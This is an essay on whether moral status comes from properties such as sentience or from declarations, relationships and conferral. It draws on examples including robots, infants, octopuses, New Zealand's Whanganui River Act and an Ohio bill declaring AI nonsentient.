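Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also ask who gave human beings the authority to decide the moral status of everything else. Their suspicion is fair, since philosophers have often chosen the ability to reason as the property that matters, and they are good at reasoning themselves. But the question is at least as awkward for declarations. If nobody has the authority to pick the property that matters, it is hard to see who has the authority to directly pick which things matter.

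A defender of the property view can also say that we discover which properties matter, whereas a club chooses its rules. Someone with a toothache knows that it is bad without being told. He may need to be persuaded that the same pain is bad in a pig, but Singer, who persuaded many people of this, was asking them to notice something that was already true. People still disagree about which properties matter, and some of them must be wrong. Such disagreement is normal when there is something to find out, and it doesn't make the answer arbitrary, as it was for the town council that could equally well have chosen green.

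The more serious charge is that powerful people have used lists of properties to exclude others. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that traits such as rationality and consciousness have been used to justify abuse, and they connect this with colonial and patriarchal power. Europeans and Americans did defend slavery and the subjection of women partly by claiming that enslaved people and women could not reason well enough to govern themselves.

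Those who defended slavery by saying that enslaved people could not reason were wrong about the facts. They also used the wrong property, since a person who reasons badly can still suffer from being whipped or sold. Critics of slavery could point out both mistakes, but only by describing what enslaved people were actually like. A list of properties that give a being moral status does harm when people treat it as complete. If sentience is claimed only to be sufficient for moral status, no one can use it to exclude anything. DeGrazia claims that it is also necessary, so he has to take more care than those readers of Singer who only wanted to extend moral status to pigs.

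Basing moral status only on relationships, instead of on properties such as sentience, would not help either. It would give little status to people who live far away or have no friends, or to animals in sheds that the public never enters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want people to look again at the individual pig that farming hides from them. That is good advice, but presumably the reason to follow it is that the pig has sentience or other capacities that matter morally.

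### How could anyone tell?

The most troublesome of these questions in practice is how to detect the property. Nobody can observe a lobster's pain directly. But someone who worries about dropping a live lobster into boiling water because it might feel pain already thinks that its pain would matter, which is why she has a reason to look for evidence. So uncertainty about which things are sentient doesn't count against the view that sentience matters, though it may leave her unable to apply that view.

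In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the Irish philosopher John Danaher tries to make sentience or capacities usable as a test of moral status. His theory, which he calls ethical behaviourism, holds that a robot should get the same status as a human being or an animal if it is roughly "performatively equivalent" to one. The phrase can mislead readers of Coeckelbergh, because Danaher is referring to how the robot itself consistently behaves, not to what people say about it.

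Danaher argues that people can't observe another creature's sensations and have to infer them from what it does. They think a dog feels pain because it yelps when someone hurts it and afterwards avoids whatever hurt it. If a robot consistently does the same, they must either grant it what they grant the dog or admit that this behaviour was never good evidence about dogs. A defender of the property view could accept this, since Danaher only insists that behaviour is enough to show that sentience is there.

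Danaher doesn't think judging by behaviour makes people easy to fool. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg and you see him jumping up and down in the street the next day, his later behaviour gives you reason to think he was pretending. Danaher applies the same reasoning to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who act just like people but experience nothing. He would treat a zombie exactly like anyone else, because no one could ever have good enough evidence that it was one.

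Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that Danaher relies too heavily on behaviour alone. He imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail like a dog when someone is kind to it. No animal behaves like that, so Danaher has nothing to compare it with. Yet if a robot dog with the same processors could feel, presumably this robot could too. Smids concludes that people ask what best explains a creature's behaviour rather than match it against another creature's. For hamsters, lions and dogs, the best explanation of how they act when injured is that they feel pain.

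Smids then imagines a robot dog that whimpers and flees when someone kicks it. It might do so because it feels pain, but its designers built it to imitate a dog in pain, which explains the whimpering at least as well. In 2020 Smids thought nobody had any idea how to build a robot that felt anything. The robot also lacks the nerves and brain structures that produce pain in a real dog. Smids sees no good reason to ignore any of this evidence.

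Danaher considered similar objections. If a woman learned that her husband of twenty years was a silicon-based alien, it would be remarkably cruel of her to decide that he no longer mattered. And a baby whose parents designed it by choosing its genes has the same moral status as any other baby.

Smids can agree that neither a silicon body nor a designer rules out moral status. He claims only that they can affect what best explains a creature's behaviour. Nobody built the husband to imitate a man in love, so the best explanation of his twenty years of kindness is still that he cares about his wife. A creature's material can also count in favour of sentience. Smids discusses the engineer Kevin Warwick, who connected a robot to living neurons grown from a rat foetus and wondered whether a large enough network of them might be conscious. People have more reason to take that possibility seriously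 because they already know that brains made of neurons can be conscious.

Smids seems to have the stronger argument. Danaher's broad notion of behaviour already includes brain activity, so it is hard to see why it should exclude how something came to behave as it does. Danaher also goes too far when he suggests that sentience can ground moral status only if it has some outward sign. Some patients have woken during surgery, unable to move or cry out because of muscle relaxants, and were in pain before anyone could tell.

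This leaves people with less certainty than Danaher offers. DeGrazia notes that robots share no evolutionary history with us, so some of the evidence usually used for animals isn't available for them. In 2022 he thought two proposals by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner were promising. One is to replace parts of a patient's brain with microchips, perhaps after surgery for a tumour, and ask whether she notices any loss of experience. But if the chips did exactly what the old tissue did, she might still say she felt fine, whatever had happened to her experience.

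The other proposal is to interview a machine about things that seem hard to grasp without being conscious, such as reincarnation or whether two people might see different colours when they both say "red". Babies and dogs would fail, so failing doesn't show that a machine isn't conscious. Passing is not conclusive either, because a machine that has learned from human writing can repeat what conscious people have written. Schneider would therefore restrict what the machine can learn before the interview. If it had never come across the idea of consciousness but began to wonder whether the people around it were conscious, that would give them some reason to wonder whether it was conscious too.

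## What can words change in what we owe?

Someone who thinks only sentient things have moral status can still accept that words change what people owe. If Ana tells Ben that she will collect him from the station at six, her words give her a duty she didn't have that morning. A defender of the performative view may ask why words that can create a duty to collect Ben can't also create a duty to a toaster.

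### Promises and the price of milk

The philosopher David Enoch has studied how people give one another reasons to act. A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that sometimes a person only points out a reason that already existed. A friend might remind a teacher who is about to do something rash that she should set her students an example. At other times, a person triggers a reason by changing the facts. If a shopkeeper raises the price of milk, the teacher has a reason to buy less of it because she already had a reason to watch what she spends.

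It seems harder to explain how a request can give someone a reason to act. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch imagines a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it, but you gain one when its author asks you to. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. He thinks it works because the author intends the request to give you a reason, you recognise that intention, and you already had some reason to do small favours for people who ask. Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* discusses promises as another way people give reasons.

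Some critics think this explanation covers too much. A robber who points a gun at you also changes the facts and so gives you a reason to hand over your wallet, but he hasn't made a request. Enoch can answer that your reason comes from the gun, whereas a friend intends her request itself to give you a reason. Whether or not that separates requests from threats, both need a reason you had before anyone spoke, such as your reason to stay alive.

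Suppose Ben is going abroad and Ana promises to look after his grandmother's brooch. If promises work by triggering, her duty comes about like this:

1. If one person promises another to do something, she owes it to him to do it.
2. Ana promised Ben to look after the brooch.
3. So Ana owes it to Ben to look after the brooch.

Step 1 was true before Ana spoke, leaving aside forced promises and promises to do something wicked. Her words made step 2 true, and the duty followed.

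Ana's duty is about the brooch, but she owes that duty to Ben. If she drops the brooch in a canal, she should apologise to him. If he tells her to sell it, she may, although the brooch hasn't changed.

If Ben had left his dog with Ana instead, he could release her from her promise to walk it every morning. But he could not make it all right for her to starve the dog, because she has an obligation to the dog too, and she had that obligation before she promised Ben anything.

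Ana might try to promise the brooch itself that she will keep it safe. According to Ruth Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers*, someone who promises to wash another person's car is bound to do so only if that person understands what the promiser is doing. A brooch understands nothing, so Ana's promise fails, but a promise to the dog would fail too. A thing can therefore have moral status even if nobody can promise it anything.

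Chang describes promising as an apparent case of a normative power, an ability to create reasons by willing them. On this view, Ana is bound because she expressed her will to be bound. Chang adds that other powers of this kind may not need an audience. Someone alone on his deathbed might forgive an old enemy and thereby give himself a reason to see that enemy differently. If people have such powers, they can do more than trigger old principles, which seems to support the idea that they could create moral status at will.

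In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All the Rest*, Murphy (2025) argues that people have no natural power to change what they owe through words alone, even when they promise. Murphy also observes that political theorists have tried to base a great deal on promises. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, for example, imagined an implicit promise to explain why people must respect one another's property.

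Grotius's idea could apply to the town that declared its toaster to matter. If the townspeople have in effect promised one another to leave the toaster alone, a man who smashes it breaks his word to his neighbours, and they can fairly reproach him. This explains much of what a declaration might achieve, and a defender of the property view can accept all of it, because the man owes his duty to the neighbours rather than to the toaster. Even if Chang's powers exist, her examples don't settle whether they can make something count that didn't already. The promise binds one person to another who already counts, and the forgiveness gives the dying man a reason concerning someone who already counted.

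### The importance of things to people

Vincent Müller, a critic of the relational approach, suggested in 2021 that robots might have a derived moral status. Ben's brooch has this kind of status, because Ana has to protect it for his sake. So does a robot dog that a child sleeps beside. A visitor who kicks it to pieces for fun wrongs the child.

Words can easily give things derived moral status. Once a mayor dedicates a slab of granite to the town's war dead, it would be wrong to use it as a kitchen counter. A dead sailor's family may care a great deal about the sailor's name on that slab, but not at all about the block that sat beside it in the mason's yard. People may have hesitated before hitting the toy insect in the experiment with Frank the robot for a similar reason, since a thing with a history may be important to somebody.

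But a thing has derived moral status only while someone cares about it. If the child outgrows her robot dog and nobody else wants it, her parents can take it to the dump, which they couldn't do with a real dog even if nobody wanted it.

People sometimes protect a thing for the sake of others, even when nobody is fond of it. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery considers giving rights to robots that feel nothing, on the grounds that people who get used to abusing lifelike machines may treat human beings worse. He uses "rights" broadly, for any protection a community gives by law or custom, including a tenant's right to a parking space. In this sense, a legislature could already give a robot rights. Flattery calls such rights indirect because nothing about the robot itself directly justifies them.

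The argument depends on a prediction about human behaviour, and if that prediction is false, the argument's reason for giving the robot rights no longer holds. Flattery also points out that people who accept the argument have some reason not to build such robots, since each one gives its owners a new way to become callous.

Few defenders of the property view would deny that declarations can create protections like these. Coeckelbergh makes a stronger claim, and some philosophers who don't share his view of language also think that relationships or decisions can raise the status of the entity itself.

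### Bringing up a person

Most people think a baby has a higher moral status than a dog, even if the two have roughly the same mental abilities. Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) explain the difference by what they call person-rearing relationships. Someone who brings up a baby can reasonably aim to raise it into a person with an adult's sophisticated abilities. The baby's smiles and babbling are then first, incomplete attempts at what adults do, and this gives them a value that a dog's behaviour lacks.

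Tannenbaum and Jaworska base a baby's status on its capacity to be brought up as a future person, whether or not anyone brings it up that way. Parents therefore don't give their baby its status by treating it as a future person, and a baby whose parents abandon it at birth still has the capacity. Parents couldn't give a toaster that capacity by reading to it.

Children with severe cognitive disabilities are harder for the account to cover, since some of them will never develop the abilities in question. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, explain the reply that an aim nobody can achieve may still guide people towards the next best thing. A father who knows that his daughter will never talk may keep talking to her because it brings her closer to other people, and on this account she needs those abilities to flourish. The account still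 requires that she be able to take part to some extent, for instance by becoming attached to him.

This reply depends on what flourishing is for a given creature. If it is whatever is good for normal members of the species, Timmerman and Fischer have a counterexample. In it, human parents have a daughter, Anomaly, whose genes have mutated so much that she belongs to a new species. She looks like any other child, but her mind will never develop beyond that of a two-year-old, which is normal for her kind. The account seems to give her a lower status than a human child with the same abilities.

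Tannenbaum and Jaworska could say that Anomaly's parents have good moral reasons to bring her up as a person anyway, and that these reasons are enough. Timmerman and Fischer reply that other people might then have good enough reasons to bring up a dog as a person. If a beloved but delusional relative asked you to do so with her dying breath, then on this view her request would raise the dog's moral status.

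They think this is absurd, and Enoch's account of requests helps explain why. The dying woman may well have given you a reason to spend your evenings teaching the dog to read, but you would be doing it for her. Her words could change what you owe her without changing what a stranger owes the dog.

Flourishing might instead depend on the highest abilities a creature had the potential to develop. In another of Timmerman and Fischer's cases, a scientist alters the genes of a puppy called Briefly so that he could grow up to be a person. She changes her mind over lunch and immediately reverses the alteration. Briefly grows into an ordinary dog. It is hard to believe that he matters more than other dogs because that morning he had the potential to become a person. These cases are a serious problem for the account, but both sides are debating which facts about a creature matter, and neither thinks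 its carers can settle its status by announcing it.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a relationship itself can give someone or something worth. They compare a painting by a great artist with a perfect copy. The two have the same intrinsic properties, but the original seems more valuable, and not just to people who like it. These philosophers think that a human being with profound disabilities can likewise gain a worth that everyone, including strangers, must respect, because a human community has taken her in and cared for her.

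The painting shows at most that a relation can make a thing valuable, not that anyone can wrong it. A vandal who slashes the original wrongs its owner and perhaps everyone who would have liked to see it. The same philosophers admit that nothing can be done for a painting's own sake, but they answer that people must treat a corpse with respect even on a desert island, where nobody would be upset. That duty is real, but people may owe it to the person who died.

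They also limit what a community can take in. Nobody can genuinely treat a table as a human being, because nobody can be kind or cruel to a table. They require a member to have some consciousness and some capacity to do well or badly, which excludes infants who are never conscious. On their view, a relationship can raise a being's worth only if the being has properties that let it be on the receiving end of the relationship.

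### Should people confer status on infants?

In *The Moral Status of Preembryos, Embryos, Fetuses, and Infants*, the American bioethicist Carson Strong (1997) thinks every attempt to show that a fetus is a person because of its intrinsic characteristics has failed. He proposes that people ought to confer some moral standing on embryos, fetuses and infants because of the consequences of doing so.

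This view comes closer than the others to letting people decide, but it also seems to allow more than Strong wants. If good consequences are enough, they might justify conferring standing on Paro, the robot seal, in a nursing home where being gentle with Paro makes the staff gentler with the residents.

However, we can have good reason to treat a thing as if it mattered even when it does not. A mother may strictly forbid her son to hurt his teddy bear because she hopes the rule will make him kinder to his sister. If he pulls off the bear's ear, he has disobeyed her but has not wronged the bear. A newborn baby, by contrast, feels pain and may have a good or bad life ahead of it, so when people adopt a rule to protect the baby, they can owe that protection to the baby itself.

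Strong defends the common view that moral standing increases during gestation, so a fetus shortly before birth has more than an embryo a few days old. He also asks what it could mean to show "respect" for such an early embryo and whether scientists may create one just for research. These questions are difficult because it is unclear how anything could go well or badly for the embryo from its own point of view.

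His argument also works only if some beings already matter. Consequences are good or bad for somebody, and they give people a reason to confer standing only if somebody's welfare counts before anyone confers it. So conferral could extend moral standing to some beings, but it couldn't be the source of all moral standing.

Birth may also change what people owe a child. In *The Moral Significance of Birth*, Warren notes that English common law treats live birth as the point at which a legal person comes into existence. She thinks birth can matter to moral rights too, because it changes the child's biological and social relationships. After a birth, for example, a father or a nurse can feed the baby, and caring for it no longer has to involve the mother's body. These large changes happen whether or not anyone announces the birth.

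### A river, an octopus and a chatbot

Legislatures can confer legal status on almost anything. In 2017 the New Zealand Parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act, which declares the Whanganui River a legal person, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities that entails. The law treats the river as a single living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea. Two people, one nominated by the Crown and one by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river, act and speak on its behalf. The Act also transferred the Crown's share of the riverbed to the river and set up a NZ$30 million fund for its health.

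None of this existed before Parliament acted. A company that wants to build on the riverbed may now have to deal with the river's representatives instead of the Crown. In Enoch's terms, the Act changed the facts, and the new facts trigger reasons people already had to obey fair laws and honour settlements. The settlement also mattered in its own right, because Māori had pressed their claims over the river since the 1870s.

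The Act did not make the Whanganui begin to matter morally, though. Many of the people who fought for it regard the river as an ancestor, and the Act includes their saying "I am the River and the River is me". In their view, Parliament was late in recognising what the river was. Someone who holds that rivers have no good of their own will say that the Act protects the river for the sake of the people who belong to it. The size of the majority that passed the Act cannot settle this disagreement about the river.

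The British government's first draft of what became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covered only vertebrates. A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics reviewed more than 300 scientific studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs. They used eight criteria, including whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether it tends its wounds and whether it gives up something it wants in order to avoid injury. They found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs, and the government added cephalopods and decapods to the bill.

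The Act does less legally than its name suggests. It set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered the welfare of sentient animals when making policy, and ministers have to respond to Parliament. It did not ban boiling lobsters alive. Legislators changed the law because of what researchers had found when they examined the animals. If Parliament had kept the original wording, an injured octopus would still feel whatever it feels now.

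The Act can also be wrong about which animals are sentient. It covers all decapods, although Birch and his colleagues had much less evidence for some shrimps than for crabs. Those shrimps count as "animals" under the Act even if they feel nothing. Ministers can add other invertebrates later, which makes sense because biologists may discover that some of them are sentient.

In September 2025, Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469. As introduced, the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient under Ohio law and deny them legal personhood. They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors, and people would remain responsible for the harm their systems caused. The declaration covered AI systems in general, regardless of what researchers later learned about any of them.

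A legislature can do most of this by declaring it. Whether a chatbot can be a company director depends on the law, and there are good reasons not to let a business use one to avoid responsibility. The word "nonsentient" is different, because whether something feels doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or says about it. Claggett's bill, even if signed into law, would not change whether any AI system feels anything.

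The bill's supporters could reply that they only want to settle how courts use the word. Judges often do this. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. Importers had to pay the duty, but the ruling didn't change what tomatoes are. On this reading, the Ohio bill would settle how courts must treat AI systems but leave open what people owe them morally.

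### Calls that report and settle

Some utterances seem to combine what the British legislators did with what the Ohio bill attempts. When a jury finds a man guilty, the jurors say that he committed the crime and also make him legally guilty. In his 1975 taxonomy, Searle put such verdicts in a separate class, which he called assertive declarations, because they claim to report a fact and also have the force of a declaration. He thought that institutions need them so that arguments about the facts can end and, in a trial, the court can jail or release the defendant. Searle also pointed out that a juror can lie in giving a verdict, while a president can't lie by declaring war.

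In June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. The umpire, Jim Joyce, called the next batter safe at first. Replays showed that the runner was out, and Joyce apologised that evening. Baseball's commissioner let the call stand, so Joyce's false report still settled the play, and the record books don't list a perfect game.

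Declarations of moral status might be of this mixed kind. Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, extends Searle's idea from single calls to whole institutions. If someone asks why the American president may command the army, one can point to an election, then to the Constitution, and then to the votes that ratified it. In the end, the Constitution is valid because people accept it as valid. But people are seldom content with "because we say so". The American revolutionaries appealed to truths about human beings, and the ancient Egyptians believed that the Pharaoh was descended from the sun god.

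According to Flynn, people hold such beliefs as claims about the world, which may be false, but by sharing them they also create a status that has practical effects. The belief that the Pharaoh was descended from the sun was false, but it gave him real power over his subjects. Flynn thinks human rights work similarly, because people who grant the status believe they are responding to something about human beings. She treats whether such beliefs are true as a question for ethics.

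This describes most public declarations about animals and people better than the comparison with money does. It also helps explain dissent. A man who hates a tax may only want a different rule, but the early Christians who refused to take part in Rome's civic religion thought it rested on something false. Someone who objects to her country's treatment of pigs usually thinks the same about that treatment.

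Flynn's account creates a difficulty for the strong version of the performative view. She argues that ordinary institutions can survive on grudging acceptance, but that those which rest on a claim to truth become precarious once enough people stop believing the claim. If everyone came to accept that moral status is only what communities create by declaring it, they could no longer believe that their declarations reported anything, and on Flynn's account the practice would risk becoming an empty show. Moral status may be harder to sustain in this way than money, which survives although people know that they made it up. Money is useful to the people who accept it, whereas duties to animals often require sacrifices, which many people make only because they think that animals really matter.

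### What the umpire is trying to track

The Icelandic philosopher Ásta gives the umpire a larger role. In *Categories We Live By* (2018), she analyses many social categories as conferred. To explain a conferred property, we have to say who confers it, by what act or attitude, in what circumstances, and what feature they are trying to track. In baseball, the umpire confers the property of being a strike by calling it during a game, and he is trying to track the ball's path through the strike zone. On this account, a pitch isn't a strike until he calls it one, though he can still make a mistake by calling a strike when the ball was wide.

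Searle would say that such a pitch counts as a strike but was not really one, while Ásta would say that it is a strike and the umpire misjudged its path. They agree on where the ball went and on the score.

Ásta thinks people also confer properties without holding any office, and she explains gender this way. In a given setting, people try to track some feature of a person, such as the shape of her body or her role at home, and then open some possibilities to her and close others. They need not announce anything or even notice what they are tracking.

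A defender of the performative view could use this to argue that people confer moral status on animals by how they speak about them and treat them, and that they are trying to track sentience when they do so. Sentience would then explain why dogs have moral status and gravel doesn't, but people would still be the ones who confer it. Sætra's point that relationships depend on properties would no longer be an objection.

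An umpire's call makes a pitch a strike because it settles the question, which lets the game continue. Hospitals and governments sometimes need to settle questions this way too. In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead because they found that her brain had stopped functioning. Her family took her, still on a ventilator, to New Jersey, which makes a religious exception to that way of determining death, and she was legally alive there until 2018.

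California and New Jersey each had to decide what doctors, insurers and parents could do, and they decided differently. In *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*, Nowak (2023) argues that a patient dies, in the sense that matters morally, when she can no longer regain consciousness, because nobody can harm or wrong her after that. If Nowak is right, whether anyone could still wrong Jahi McMath depended on her brain, and moving her from one state to the other can't have changed it. Each state's declaration settled the legal question there, but people could still ask whether either state was right about her.

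A baseball fan can say that Joyce's runner was safe because Joyce's call was final, but nobody makes final calls about moral status. Suppose a government committee concludes that crabs feel nothing, and cooks rely on its report for twenty years until better experiments show that crabs feel pain. The cooks may have a good excuse, but they will say that the committee was wrong about crabs all along, not that crabs had no moral status until the new experiments.

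The defender might give up final calls and rely on Ásta's informal kind of conferral. A boy can be unpopular at school although no official has ruled on it, and he stays unpopular as long as his classmates avoid him. Perhaps moral status is like popularity, except that people try to track sentience when they confer it. A creature's moral status would then change whenever enough people changed how they treated it.

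This version has trouble with creatures that people misjudge. Joyce's mistake was unfair to Galarraga because Galarraga was a player in the game, and the other people in it already owed him an honest and careful call. Suppose that a community tries to track sentience and overlooks crabs. If crabs get their moral status only from how the community treats them, they have none. The community has made a factual mistake, but neither it nor the cooks have been unfair to the crabs. Anyone who thinks the mistake was unfair to them has to suppose that people already owed crabs something.

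The defender could reply that the crabs' claim to a fair call comes from a rule the community adopted, as Galarraga's came from the rules of baseball. But if the rule is that every sentient being counts, a crab counts as soon as it is sentient. People who later say whether crabs feel are only reporting a fact, correctly or not.
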